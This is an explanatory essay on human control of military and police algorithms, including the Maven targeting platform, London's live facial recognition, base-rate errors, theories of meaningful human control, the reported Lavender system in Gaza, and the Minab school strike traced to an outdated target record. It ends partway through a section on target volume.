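# Human control of military and police algorithms: complete data, known limits, and verification and validation

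## What military and police algorithms do, and where people decide

Armed forces, border agencies and police forces collect far more material than their staff can look at, such as drone video, passenger lists, images of faces in the street and years of crime reports. They use algorithms to pick out the few items that seem to matter. Most of this software is decision support: it ranks, flags or recommends, and a person formally decides what to do. Some weapons, however, carry out part of an attack without new instructions. The operator is the person who acts on the output, such as a targeting officer, border guard or detective.

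### Four families of system

Target nomination software proposes things to attack. The US armed forces use the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models find possible targets in live satellite and drone video, and the platform shows each one in a yellow box on the user's screen. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck without it. Weapons with autonomous functions also rely on algorithms. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself to a target that a person has picked, while a fully autonomous weapon would also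 pick the target.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police in London use it several times a week, usually from a van, with about 18,000 people on the list. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, they used static cameras instead. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests from the pilot.

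Traveller risk scoring identifies people who resemble earlier cases, whether or not they are on a watchlist. US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System compares booking and border records with watchlists and with patterns that analysts have drawn from past investigations, then flags some travellers for closer examination.

Predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department used until 2020, used the type, place and time of past crimes to mark squares on a map, about 150 metres on a side, for extra patrols. Such forecasts can repeat past prejudice. *Meaningful human control in defence applications*, from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, cites a 2020 Amnesty International report which concluded that police systems of this kind discriminated in ways people did not notice.

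Operators can check the output of some of these systems more easily than others. An officer who doubts a face match can ask for a passport, but no document can prove that a traveller flagged as a risk is harmless. When a patrol finds no crime in an area marked by a forecast, it cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or its own presence deterred the crime. When a system nominates a target for a strike, the operator has to check the target before the strike takes place.

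### From a camera to an arrest, or to a strike

Facial recognition is the easiest case to follow from start to finish because British police forces publish their procedures. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, sets out the steps in its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), and the Metropolitan Police follows much the same ones.

| Step | What happens | What a person can change |
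|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A senior officer authorises the deployment and staff choose the watchlist and camera positions | Who is on the list, and where and for how long the cameras run |
| Capture | Cameras record each passing face and software turns it into a set of numbers | A commander can suspend or end the deployment |
| Score | Software compares those numbers with every entry on the watchlist | Nothing, for any single face |
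| Threshold | A score that reaches a pre-set level raises an alert | The level, before the deployment starts |
| Review | Trained staff compare the two images | Whether to approach the person |
| Action | An officer asks questions and checks identity | Whether to arrest, take another step or let the person go |

The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. The Metropolitan Police set theirs at 0.64, which is a point on the software's own similarity scale, not a 64 per cent chance that the two images show the same person. On 18 March 2026, in Wood Green in north London, their cameras scanned an estimated 31,360 faces in five and a quarter hours. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records 22 alerts from that session, of which 20 were true and two false. Officers made ten arrests and took no action on 11 alerts, at least nine of which were true.

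Human review covers only those 22 alerts, so it can correct a wrong alert but cannot catch a missed match. Nobody examined the other 31,000 or so faces, and the software deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match. If a listed person walked past and scored 0.63, officers received no alert.

An officer's doubt at that step does not always change the outcome. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, with a watchlist entry for his brother. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, recount that officers doubted whether he was the man on the list, yet questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. Asking questions is arguably how an officer resolves a doubt, but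 the threat of arrest is harder to defend on that ground. British Transport Police tell their officers that an alert alone cannot justify arrest, search or detention. Thompson's original claim was settled with a payment to him. The judges decided only whether the Metropolitan Police's newer policy leaves officers too much discretion, and they ruled in the force's favour.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him describing the first step as "left click, right click, left click", which turns an object on the screen into a detection and moves it into a workflow. The user then compares the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike by time, distance and fuel, chooses one and orders the attack. Analysts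 are supposed to review the software's labels during this process. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers of the demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war, and that the video did not cover everything the platform does.

That complaint may well be right, but the public figures are not enough to confirm or refute it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds across the whole force. Many teams work at once, and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before, so we cannot tell from the average how long anyone spent on a given target. That would require records of review times and of how often analysts reject a detection.

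### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about such systems rely heavily on three labels. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) relates these to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which classifies systems by the operator's role and gives little weight to how advanced the technology is. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation with no further intervention.

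The directive applies to weapon systems, but people also use "human in the loop" more loosely to describe decision support. London's facial recognition and Maven both have a human in the loop in this looser sense, because someone must approve any action before it happens.

Commanders and lawyers can use labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" to tell whether force can occur without a further human act. The labels describe a person's place in the sequence, but not what that person knows or has time to do. Two analysts, for example, might have the same detection on screen. One opens the original video, looks up the building, finds that the record is six years old and sends the case back. The other has 300 detections waiting and approves this one at a glance. Both are in the loop, as is an operator who selects a group of targets without having seen each one. An operator on the loop who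 has a slow weapon, a clear picture and a working stop button may have more influence over the outcome than someone in the loop who approves in a hurry.

Under US policy, human involvement does not have to mean manual control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the setting. This flexibility makes sense for a rule that must cover both guided missiles and air-defence batteries, but it leaves the quality of the judgment to be worked out case by case. AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark wrote with 49 practitioners and experts, distinguishes genuine from nominal human agency. A person with genuine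 agency can foresee what the system will do in that context, decide in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used. An analyst who has only an approve button cannot reliably do any of these things.

### Wrong alerts, missed cases and base rates

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, as with Thompson, and a false negative is a real case that it misses. Raising the threshold means fewer innocent people trigger alerts, but the system also misses more of the people the police want. British Transport Police warn their officers that crowding can increase both kinds of error at once. Officers can discover a false positive by checking the person's identity, but nobody can count missed matches in ordinary use, so the Metropolitan Police's deployment record has no column for them.

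How far an operator should trust an alert also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Suppose a border agency screens 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 10 are real threats. Its system detects 99 per cent of threats and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless traveller in a thousand. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 threats and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless travellers. The guards therefore receive about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1 in 100 is correct.

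If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one input at a time shows how much each one affects that share.

| Threats per million travellers | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | about 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
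| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.01% | about 10 | about 100 | about 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |

Cutting false positives tenfold helps a lot, as does looking where threats are more common, but perfect detection barely helps. Accuracy, meaning the share of travellers classified correctly, is close to useless as a measure here, because the system in the first row scores 99.9 per cent while a program that never raised an alert would score 99.999 per cent. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, counts the rarity of events such as terrorist attacks among the central questions about whether machine learning can work in this field.

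The imaginary border system still has value because it narrows the search from 1 traveller in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If an alert meant only two minutes of polite questions for a harmless person, many agencies would accept those odds. The same odds would be intolerable if an alert led straight to detention, let alone a missile strike.

Real systems can have lower false alert rates than the example. A trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 used the same 0.1 per cent as its target, which would have allowed seven or eight false alerts among roughly 7,500 faces. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that there were none. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police claims 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025, or about four per million.

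The false alert rate depends heavily on the denominator. For the Wood Green session, the force gives a rate of 0.006 per cent, which is two false alerts divided by all the faces seen. That figure is relevant to a member of the public who wonders about walking down the street. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were false, which was two of 22, or 9 per cent.

When few of the people scanned are on the watchlist, even a system with a very low error rate can produce only false alerts. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a campaign group whose director was the other claimant in the Thompson case, relays figures from a British Transport Police pilot that scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The rate of false alerts per face is as low as the Metropolitan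 Police's. The most likely reason the pilot produced no correct matches is that few listed people passed the cameras, since British Transport Police typically use lists of several hundred to a few thousand names. But the system may also have missed some who did pass, and the published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

An average error rate can also hide which groups the errors affect most. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them black, in the year to September 2025. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate for any group, but they are enough to justify asking for error rates by group.

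An operator cannot work out any of these rates from the screen, so they have to come from testing, which has two parts. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, such as a false alert rate below 0.1 per cent. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification does what its users need in the real setting, such as finding the people they seek in a crowded station. The border guard, the constable and the targeting officer can each approve or reject what the software shows them, but whether their approval counts as control depends on the data, the system and the person.

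## What meaningful human control requires

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for control in which a person has the information, understanding, time and authority to change what a system does, and can answer for it. Approving every output is not enough, because a person can do that and still have no influence over what the system does. The phrase came out of a campaign against autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to a detective with a list of face matches.

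### From a campaign to a wider debate

British campaigners began circulating the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The UK government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and had said that this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy and law, called on the government to explain what its promise meant.

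Article 36 proposed three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects, and why a person or system suggested the object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

These requirements applied to each attack. One attack might include several objects, but a weapon would be outside meaningful control if it went on to make further attacks that each needed fresh thought about target and context. Somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, and the campaigners held that this alone was not enough. Two months later, in a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a UK minister gave almost the opposite assurance. He repeated that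 weapons would always be under human control, and added that a person always set the parameters when defensive systems ran automatically.

By 2014 many people had shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warned that it had become unclear whether this meant control over a weapon system as a whole, its critical functions or each attack. An army might honestly claim to control a weapon system as a whole without controlling each attack.

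Campaigners also began to worry about people who simply follow a computer's prompts. Roff and Moyes's (2016) briefing for UN delegates in Geneva, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, started from the premise that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, published the same month, added requirements for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information and timely judgement. This extended the idea to decision-support systems, in which a person formally makes every decision.

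Researchers have since applied the term well beyond weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the purpose of such control is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system has done.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known theory of how to avoid such gaps is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). They begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to good reasons, and brainwashing can leave a person acting on a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines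 as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions that the whole system of people, software and devices must meet.

They call one of these conditions tracking. The whole arrangement must respond to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, in a way that people can demonstrate and check, however many models and devices stand between a person and the final effect. This has a factual side, because a system cannot respond to a reason for holding fire if it fails to register the fact behind that reason. For the factual side they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Consider a sensor system that reports whether children are present at a target. It tracks their presence if both of these statements hold:

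- if children were there, the system would report them;
- if no children were there, the system would not report any.

Both statements concern what *would* happen, so a run of correct results cannot establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A probabilistic system can still pass the test, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

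The other condition, tracing, concerns people. The system's conduct must lead back to at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy it, who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

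A drunk driver cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, an operator may be unable to prevent a wrongful strike at the last moment, while someone who made an earlier decision may be responsible for it.

One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition at the same time. Suppose the programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for its use but, for lack of training, overestimate what it can do. No one has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a loss of meaningful human control, even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

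Under their theory, a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when it is used unlawfully. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack, satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and its conduct can be traced back to her. The reasons that a system tracks may also be those of a designer, a legislator or a general rather than the operator's. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control in this sense even if its operator has no control over it.

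### Four conditions for the person who decides

For a particular officer with a particular recommendation on the screen, we need a narrower test. A person controls a decision only if that person:

1. has the facts on which the decision turns;
2. knows what the system can and cannot do;
3. has the time and the authority to refuse its output; and
4. is using a system whose behaviour someone has tested in conditions like the present ones.

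If any of these is missing, then approving the output is not controlling the decision, even if the result happens to be good.

Meaningful human control first requires correct facts. For example, a targeting officer is reviewing a building that the database lists as a barracks, but the soldiers left two years ago and families have moved in. Although she understands the software, has an hour to review the target and is allowed to refuse, she will still approve the strike because all the information she can see supports it.

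A border guard may have a complete file and still misunderstand the system. A guard who mistakes a detection rate of 99 per cent for the chance that an alert is right will treat harmless people as near-certain threats. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists ignorance of the system as one of three ways in which awareness fails, along with too much trust in the machine and too little knowledge of its surroundings.

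The condition people discuss most is having enough time. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues point out in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* that automated systems can work too fast, and on too much data, for anyone to monitor them. Authority gets less attention but may matter as much. An analyst who spots an error and has all afternoon to deal with it still can't act on it if the analyst's orders are to treat the output as settled. Paperwork can have a milder version of the same effect when a refusal needs a written justification and an approval needs only a click.

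Testing is needed to provide the knowledge of the system that condition 2 asks for. An operator who believes, correctly, that an untested system works in dense fog has made a lucky guess. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw a comparison with an airline pilot, who ought to check before take-off, or have others check, whether the collision-avoidance system will let them do what they should in an emergency. Pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of this, and the designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. A test also covers a particular version of the software, used with particular settings in a particular kind of place, and its result may no longer apply if any of these changes.

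The conditions have to be matters of degree, with a higher bar where the harm is worse and harder to undo. If condition 1 were absolute, nobody would ever satisfy it, and we would have to conclude, implausibly, that the artillery officers who fired on old maps and rumours long before there were algorithms never controlled their guns. Because the conditions are matters of degree, nobody can derive a minimum number of seconds or a maximum age for a record from the definition alone, but it is still enough to identify the clear failures.

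Several people may meet the four conditions between them. In large organisations, an engineer normally knows the algorithm's limits, an analyst has the facts and a commander has the authority. This arrangement fails when the commander never learns what the engineer and the analyst know.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most discussed test of these requirements is a program that the Israeli army reportedly used to choose people to kill. *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and had used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024), which covered the story a day later, noted that such killings had previously required a thorough assessment showing that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

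According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers had trained it on data about known operatives, and it searched for similar characteristics in everyone else. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the list of potential targets held 37,000 names.

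About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these targets by hand and found that the software was right about their affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved it for general use. The sources told +972 Magazine that from then on officers had, in effect, to treat its output as an order and were not required to ask why it had picked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, they checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer identified as "B." spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. Expected civilian casualties were examined separately before the bombing.

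The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

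The two accounts of what analysts did conflict less than they seem to. The military describes its directives, while the officers describe their practice, and units may skip an independent examination that the rules require. But the accounts cannot both be right about what the software does. Besides its interviews, +972 Magazine has footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described a tool that rated people by their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had used it in 2021. This evidence makes the blanket denial hard to accept, at least for the earlier tool, but it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the results in 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, which leaves open how those targets were then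 vetted. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

If the six officers are right, a human was in the loop for every strike but was not in control, because the officer did not look at the evidence that the target was a fighter, on which the decision depended. By their account, he knew that about one target in ten was wrong, which is more than many operators know about their software, but he could not tell which. Checking the target's sex could catch a phone that had passed to a man's wife. If the phone had passed to his son or brother, which B. called a common error, the check would wrongly confirm the target.

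Policy seems to have set the pace of the checks at least as much as lack of time did. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so on these figures the working day had room for longer ones. Another officer said that war leaves no time to investigate every target, but the sources also describe superiors who shouted for more targets and a protocol that required no further checks.

The test sample was big enough, since with 400 cases chance alone would move a result of 90 per cent by only about three points either way. But on days when the list ran out, B. recalled, the army attacked at a lower threshold. If the score works at all, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so the share of wrong targets should have gone up. The sources mention police officers and civil defence workers appearing in the output when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, but they do not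 mention a second sample. If the original error rate had held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list would not have belonged to a military wing. For a list of that size at a lower threshold, the number would probably be higher. Not everyone on the list was bombed, so these figures are not counts of deaths.

Commanders did, however, control the policy. They chose the threshold, accepted the error rate, waived the review and decided to bomb men in their homes. On the theory of tracking and tracing, their system may well have been under meaningful human control, because it served their reasons and its conduct can be traced to people who knew its error rate. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine for its follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, similarly described the killing as the result of concerted human decisions. This is a reason to keep asking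 who controls what, because a general can control a policy covering 37,000 targets while nobody controls the decision about any one of them. The campaigners had asked in 2013 for control over each attack.

B. defended the method by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and revenge do distort judgement, and a person in the loop could make more mistakes than the software. But the 90 per cent figure itself depends on careful human review, because staff produced it by checking a sample by hand and treating their own verdicts as the standard. The army then used the figure to justify dispensing with such review. Nobody appears to have measured whether unhurried analysts would have done better than the software on the remaining targets.

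If the military's description is accurate, analysts may have been in control. To show this, the army would have to produce records of how long the analysts spent on each target, what they looked at and how many targets they rejected.

### What is the control for?

People want different things from a human decision-maker, though the argument so far has assumed they all want the same thing. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), combines dignity, compliance with the law and accountability in one case for control. Critics object that a general demand for control is unhelpful without a stated purpose, because different purposes require a person at different points in the process. The table applies five such purposes to a 20-second check of the kind B. described.

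| Purpose of human control | Where the person belongs | What a 20-second check contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | Wherever tests show that a person reduces errors, which may be only at the decision to deploy | Little, unless it catches the errors that the software makes |
| Someone to answer for harm | With a person who had good grounds to believe the output | A name, but not the grounds |
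| Respect for the person harmed | At the last step before the harm | The right position, with hardly any thought in it |
| Consent and challenge by those affected | Among the public and the people scored, who can question the result | Nothing |
| Confidence in the institution | Anywhere visible | A good deal, as long as nobody knows how short it is |

These purposes can conflict. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may be safest if no one has to approve each shot, so if safety were the only concern, a person would just decide whether to switch them on. Someone who cares about the dignity of a human target will insist that a person make the final decision to use force, even if that person adds a few errors.

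The objection shows that no single set of conditions fits every case. The four conditions serve the first two purposes in the table, since they describe what a person needs to catch mistakes and to be fairly answerable for them. They do much less for dignity and almost nothing for consent, because even a perfectly informed border guard gives travellers no say in how the state scores them. An agency that adds a reviewer should therefore say which purpose the reviewer serves, and it should probably tell the public if that purpose is the one in the table's last row.

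### Choosing what to delegate

Robbins argues that supervising outputs comes too late, and that governments should first decide what machine learning is for and keep some decisions away from it altogether. He would not use it to make decisions that need an explanation, which he suggests are value judgements with morally significant consequences, such as whom to put under surveillance, detain or shoot.

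He is sceptical of the popular remedy of making the software explain itself. A person can use an explanation to check whether the machine relied on acceptable criteria only if they already know what those criteria are, and in that case they could write the criteria into ordinary software or apply them directly. If nobody can state the criteria, there is nothing to compare the explanation with.

Robbins proposes that agencies instead put an "envelope" around each algorithm by specifying its training data, expected inputs, possible outputs, function and the boundaries within which it may operate, so that people can decide where and when to use it. The envelope is one of four conditions he considers necessary for meaningful human control. The others are that developers train the algorithm on data collected in line with liberal democratic values, that the people it is meant to protect help to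 legitimise the tasks it is given, and that machines are not used to produce outputs that require an explanation.

In Lavender's case, "this man is a militant whom we may kill" is a judgement about how to treat someone. One of the officers who used the software found the boundary vague, and asked whether a person who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. Adding ten minutes to the 20-second review would not have answered his question. A face match is a more suitable output for a machine, because "these two images show the same person" is true or false and an officer can check it.

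The distinction between factual and evaluative outputs blurs in practice. A score for "resembles earlier smugglers" is a statistical statement until a guard reads it as "search this person". Even after an agency has chosen a suitable task, it needs tests to establish where the envelope ends and someone to notice when an input falls outside it. Robbins's argument therefore adds the choice of task to the decisions that people must control, without making the later ones unnecessary.

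### Judgement before release

Military lawyers often argue that soldiers exercise judgement before a weapon is launched. On this view, a commander who has studied the target and chosen a suitable weapon has exercised control, even though nobody steers an artillery shell in flight. The legal scholar Mark Roorda applies this view to autonomous weapons. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will release such weapons only where the weapons can be expected to behave as intended, and that commanders are clearly to blame if they release them elsewhere. Others, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision close in time to each attack.

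Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures will be enough. Before releasing such a weapon, a commander would have to judge whether it can comply with the law in that area, whether the mission calls for closer supervision, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well the operators have been trained. Commanders may have an official duty to assess all this but lack the ability to do so.

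The case for judgement in advance also weakens the longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers. A commander who fires a missile at a radar station in empty desert knows nearly everything that matters at launch, but one who sends a drone to search a city all day relies on information about the streets that will be out of date hours before the search ends.

The best defence available to Lavender's users is probably a version of the same argument, that the army judged the whole class of targets in advance by sampling it and so did not need to judge each one. But a judgement made in advance covers only the conditions under which it was made, and by B.'s account the threshold changed with the demand for targets.

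### Too vague for law?

Lawyers have a more practical complaint, because meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of existing humanitarian law (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). The United States has criticised the term as subjective and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not much more precise. This vagueness matters because a soldier who may face prosecution is entitled to know in advance what the rule requires.

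Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that helped states talk to one another without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. They add that its substance still has to be worked out. Article 36 itself has called the phrase a placeholder.

The law of war can work with imprecise terms. It already forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, though no formula defines "excessive". By arguing over cases, commanders, courts and governments have made the word clear enough for soldiers to apply, and they could do the same for "meaningful".

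States could adopt the phrase and decide for themselves what satisfies it, as the British minister did when he offered the setting of parameters as proof of control. The word "attack" is another weak point. If a government may call a week of strikes across a province one attack, a single approval covers all of them, and Article 36 warned in 2016 that a broad enough reading would dilute human legal judgement until it meant nothing. A treaty or a national rule could guard against both problems by leaving "meaningful" undefined and specifying what an armed force must be able to show for each strike: which records the officer saw and how old they were, how long the review took, whether the officer could refuse and how often anyone did, and which tests covered the software at the threshold then in use.

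## When the data are incomplete or out of date

An officer who reviews a target, a face match or a patrol map relies on records that other people made earlier. Data are complete for a given decision, regardless of how many records there are, when they include every fact the decision depends on, are up to date, and cover the people and places concerned.

### Four kinds of gap

A fact may be missing because nobody recorded it, or out of date because the world changed after it was correctly recorded. It may also be stored in a system that does not connect to the one the operator uses. Whole groups and places may be under-recorded, so that the collection gives a false picture even though every entry is accurate.

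| Gap | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A clinic opens in a rented house and no agency lists it | An ordinary house |
| Out-of-date fact | A court withdraws a warrant but nobody takes the man off the watchlist | A wanted man |
| Unconnected system | One agency clears a traveller, but its files have no link to the border guard's database | A traveller under suspicion |
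| Under-recording | People in one district rarely report burglaries | A district with few burglaries |

Accurate software does not by itself fix incomplete or outdated data. In the warrant example, even if the camera system matches the face perfectly, the officer will still stop a man who has no active warrant.

A program can distinguish two cases only if its inputs for them differ. If a working barracks and a former barracks full of schoolchildren have identical target records, a program that reads only those records must treat them alike, and more training will not change that. To tell them apart, it needs another input, such as a recent photograph or a note in a different file. Software can help find these, but only after somebody has given it access and told it to look.

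A program can also warn that a record is old, which can be a sign of error but doesn't prove it. Suppose 1 per cent of sites change their use each year and none change back. After ten years, about 90 per cent of the records are still right (0.99 to the power of 10 is 0.904), so a list of 1,000 sites contains about 96 wrong ones. The program can estimate that number from the records' dates and the rate of change, but it cannot identify which records are wrong.

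Under-recording is harder to notice because collecting more of the same data does not reveal it. Ten years of burglary reports from a district where people distrust the police give a steadier estimate than one year, but both underestimate the number of burglaries.

Data need upkeep even after their errors have been removed. In *Bytes and Battles*, Afina and Grand-Clément (2024) distinguish data cleaning, which removes errors from a dataset, from data hygiene, which keeps the data accurate and relevant for as long as people use them. They also stress that data shape a system at every stage, from training through testing to use. Even if a developer trains an image-recognition model on flawless pictures, the officer who uses it might rely on a target record from ten years ago.

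### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Bombing had begun that morning, and teachers were calling parents to pick up their children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school, according to Hindustan Times.

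Counts of the people killed in the US strike that hit an Iranian school differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's count is more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

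The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Three accounts together show how the site changed while its target record did not: the satellite analysis in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, CNN's reporting as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' reporting as relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

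| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound |
| 2015–16 | Walls go up between them, and the school gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notes the changes in a digital tool that has no link to the target database |
| 2022 | More walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
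| 2026 | The target record still classifies the site as military, and US forces strike it |

The information that should have stopped the strike existed, but the target record was out of date and the correction was in an unconnected system. Staff looked at the building several more times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the record. Information about the school was also public online, where Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

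The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, gives each site a "basic encyclopedia" number and assigns an agency to keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the body responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command. The same person suggested that the volume of targets passing through the database could have overwhelmed the analysts.

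The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, congressional auditors pointed to long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some of the target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. So the armed forces knew about the weakness long before the war with Iran.

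Accounts of what the record contained differ in some details. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) describes a "target coding" from the DIA that labelled the school building as a military target. One of The Washington Post's sources said the record identified the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether US forces had confused it with the school. If they had, the cause would be a mistaken location, and the record's age would matter less. Later reporting mostly supports the explanation that the record was outdated.

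### A thousand targets in a few days

Planners had little time to find the mistake. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's findings, reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war and that staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

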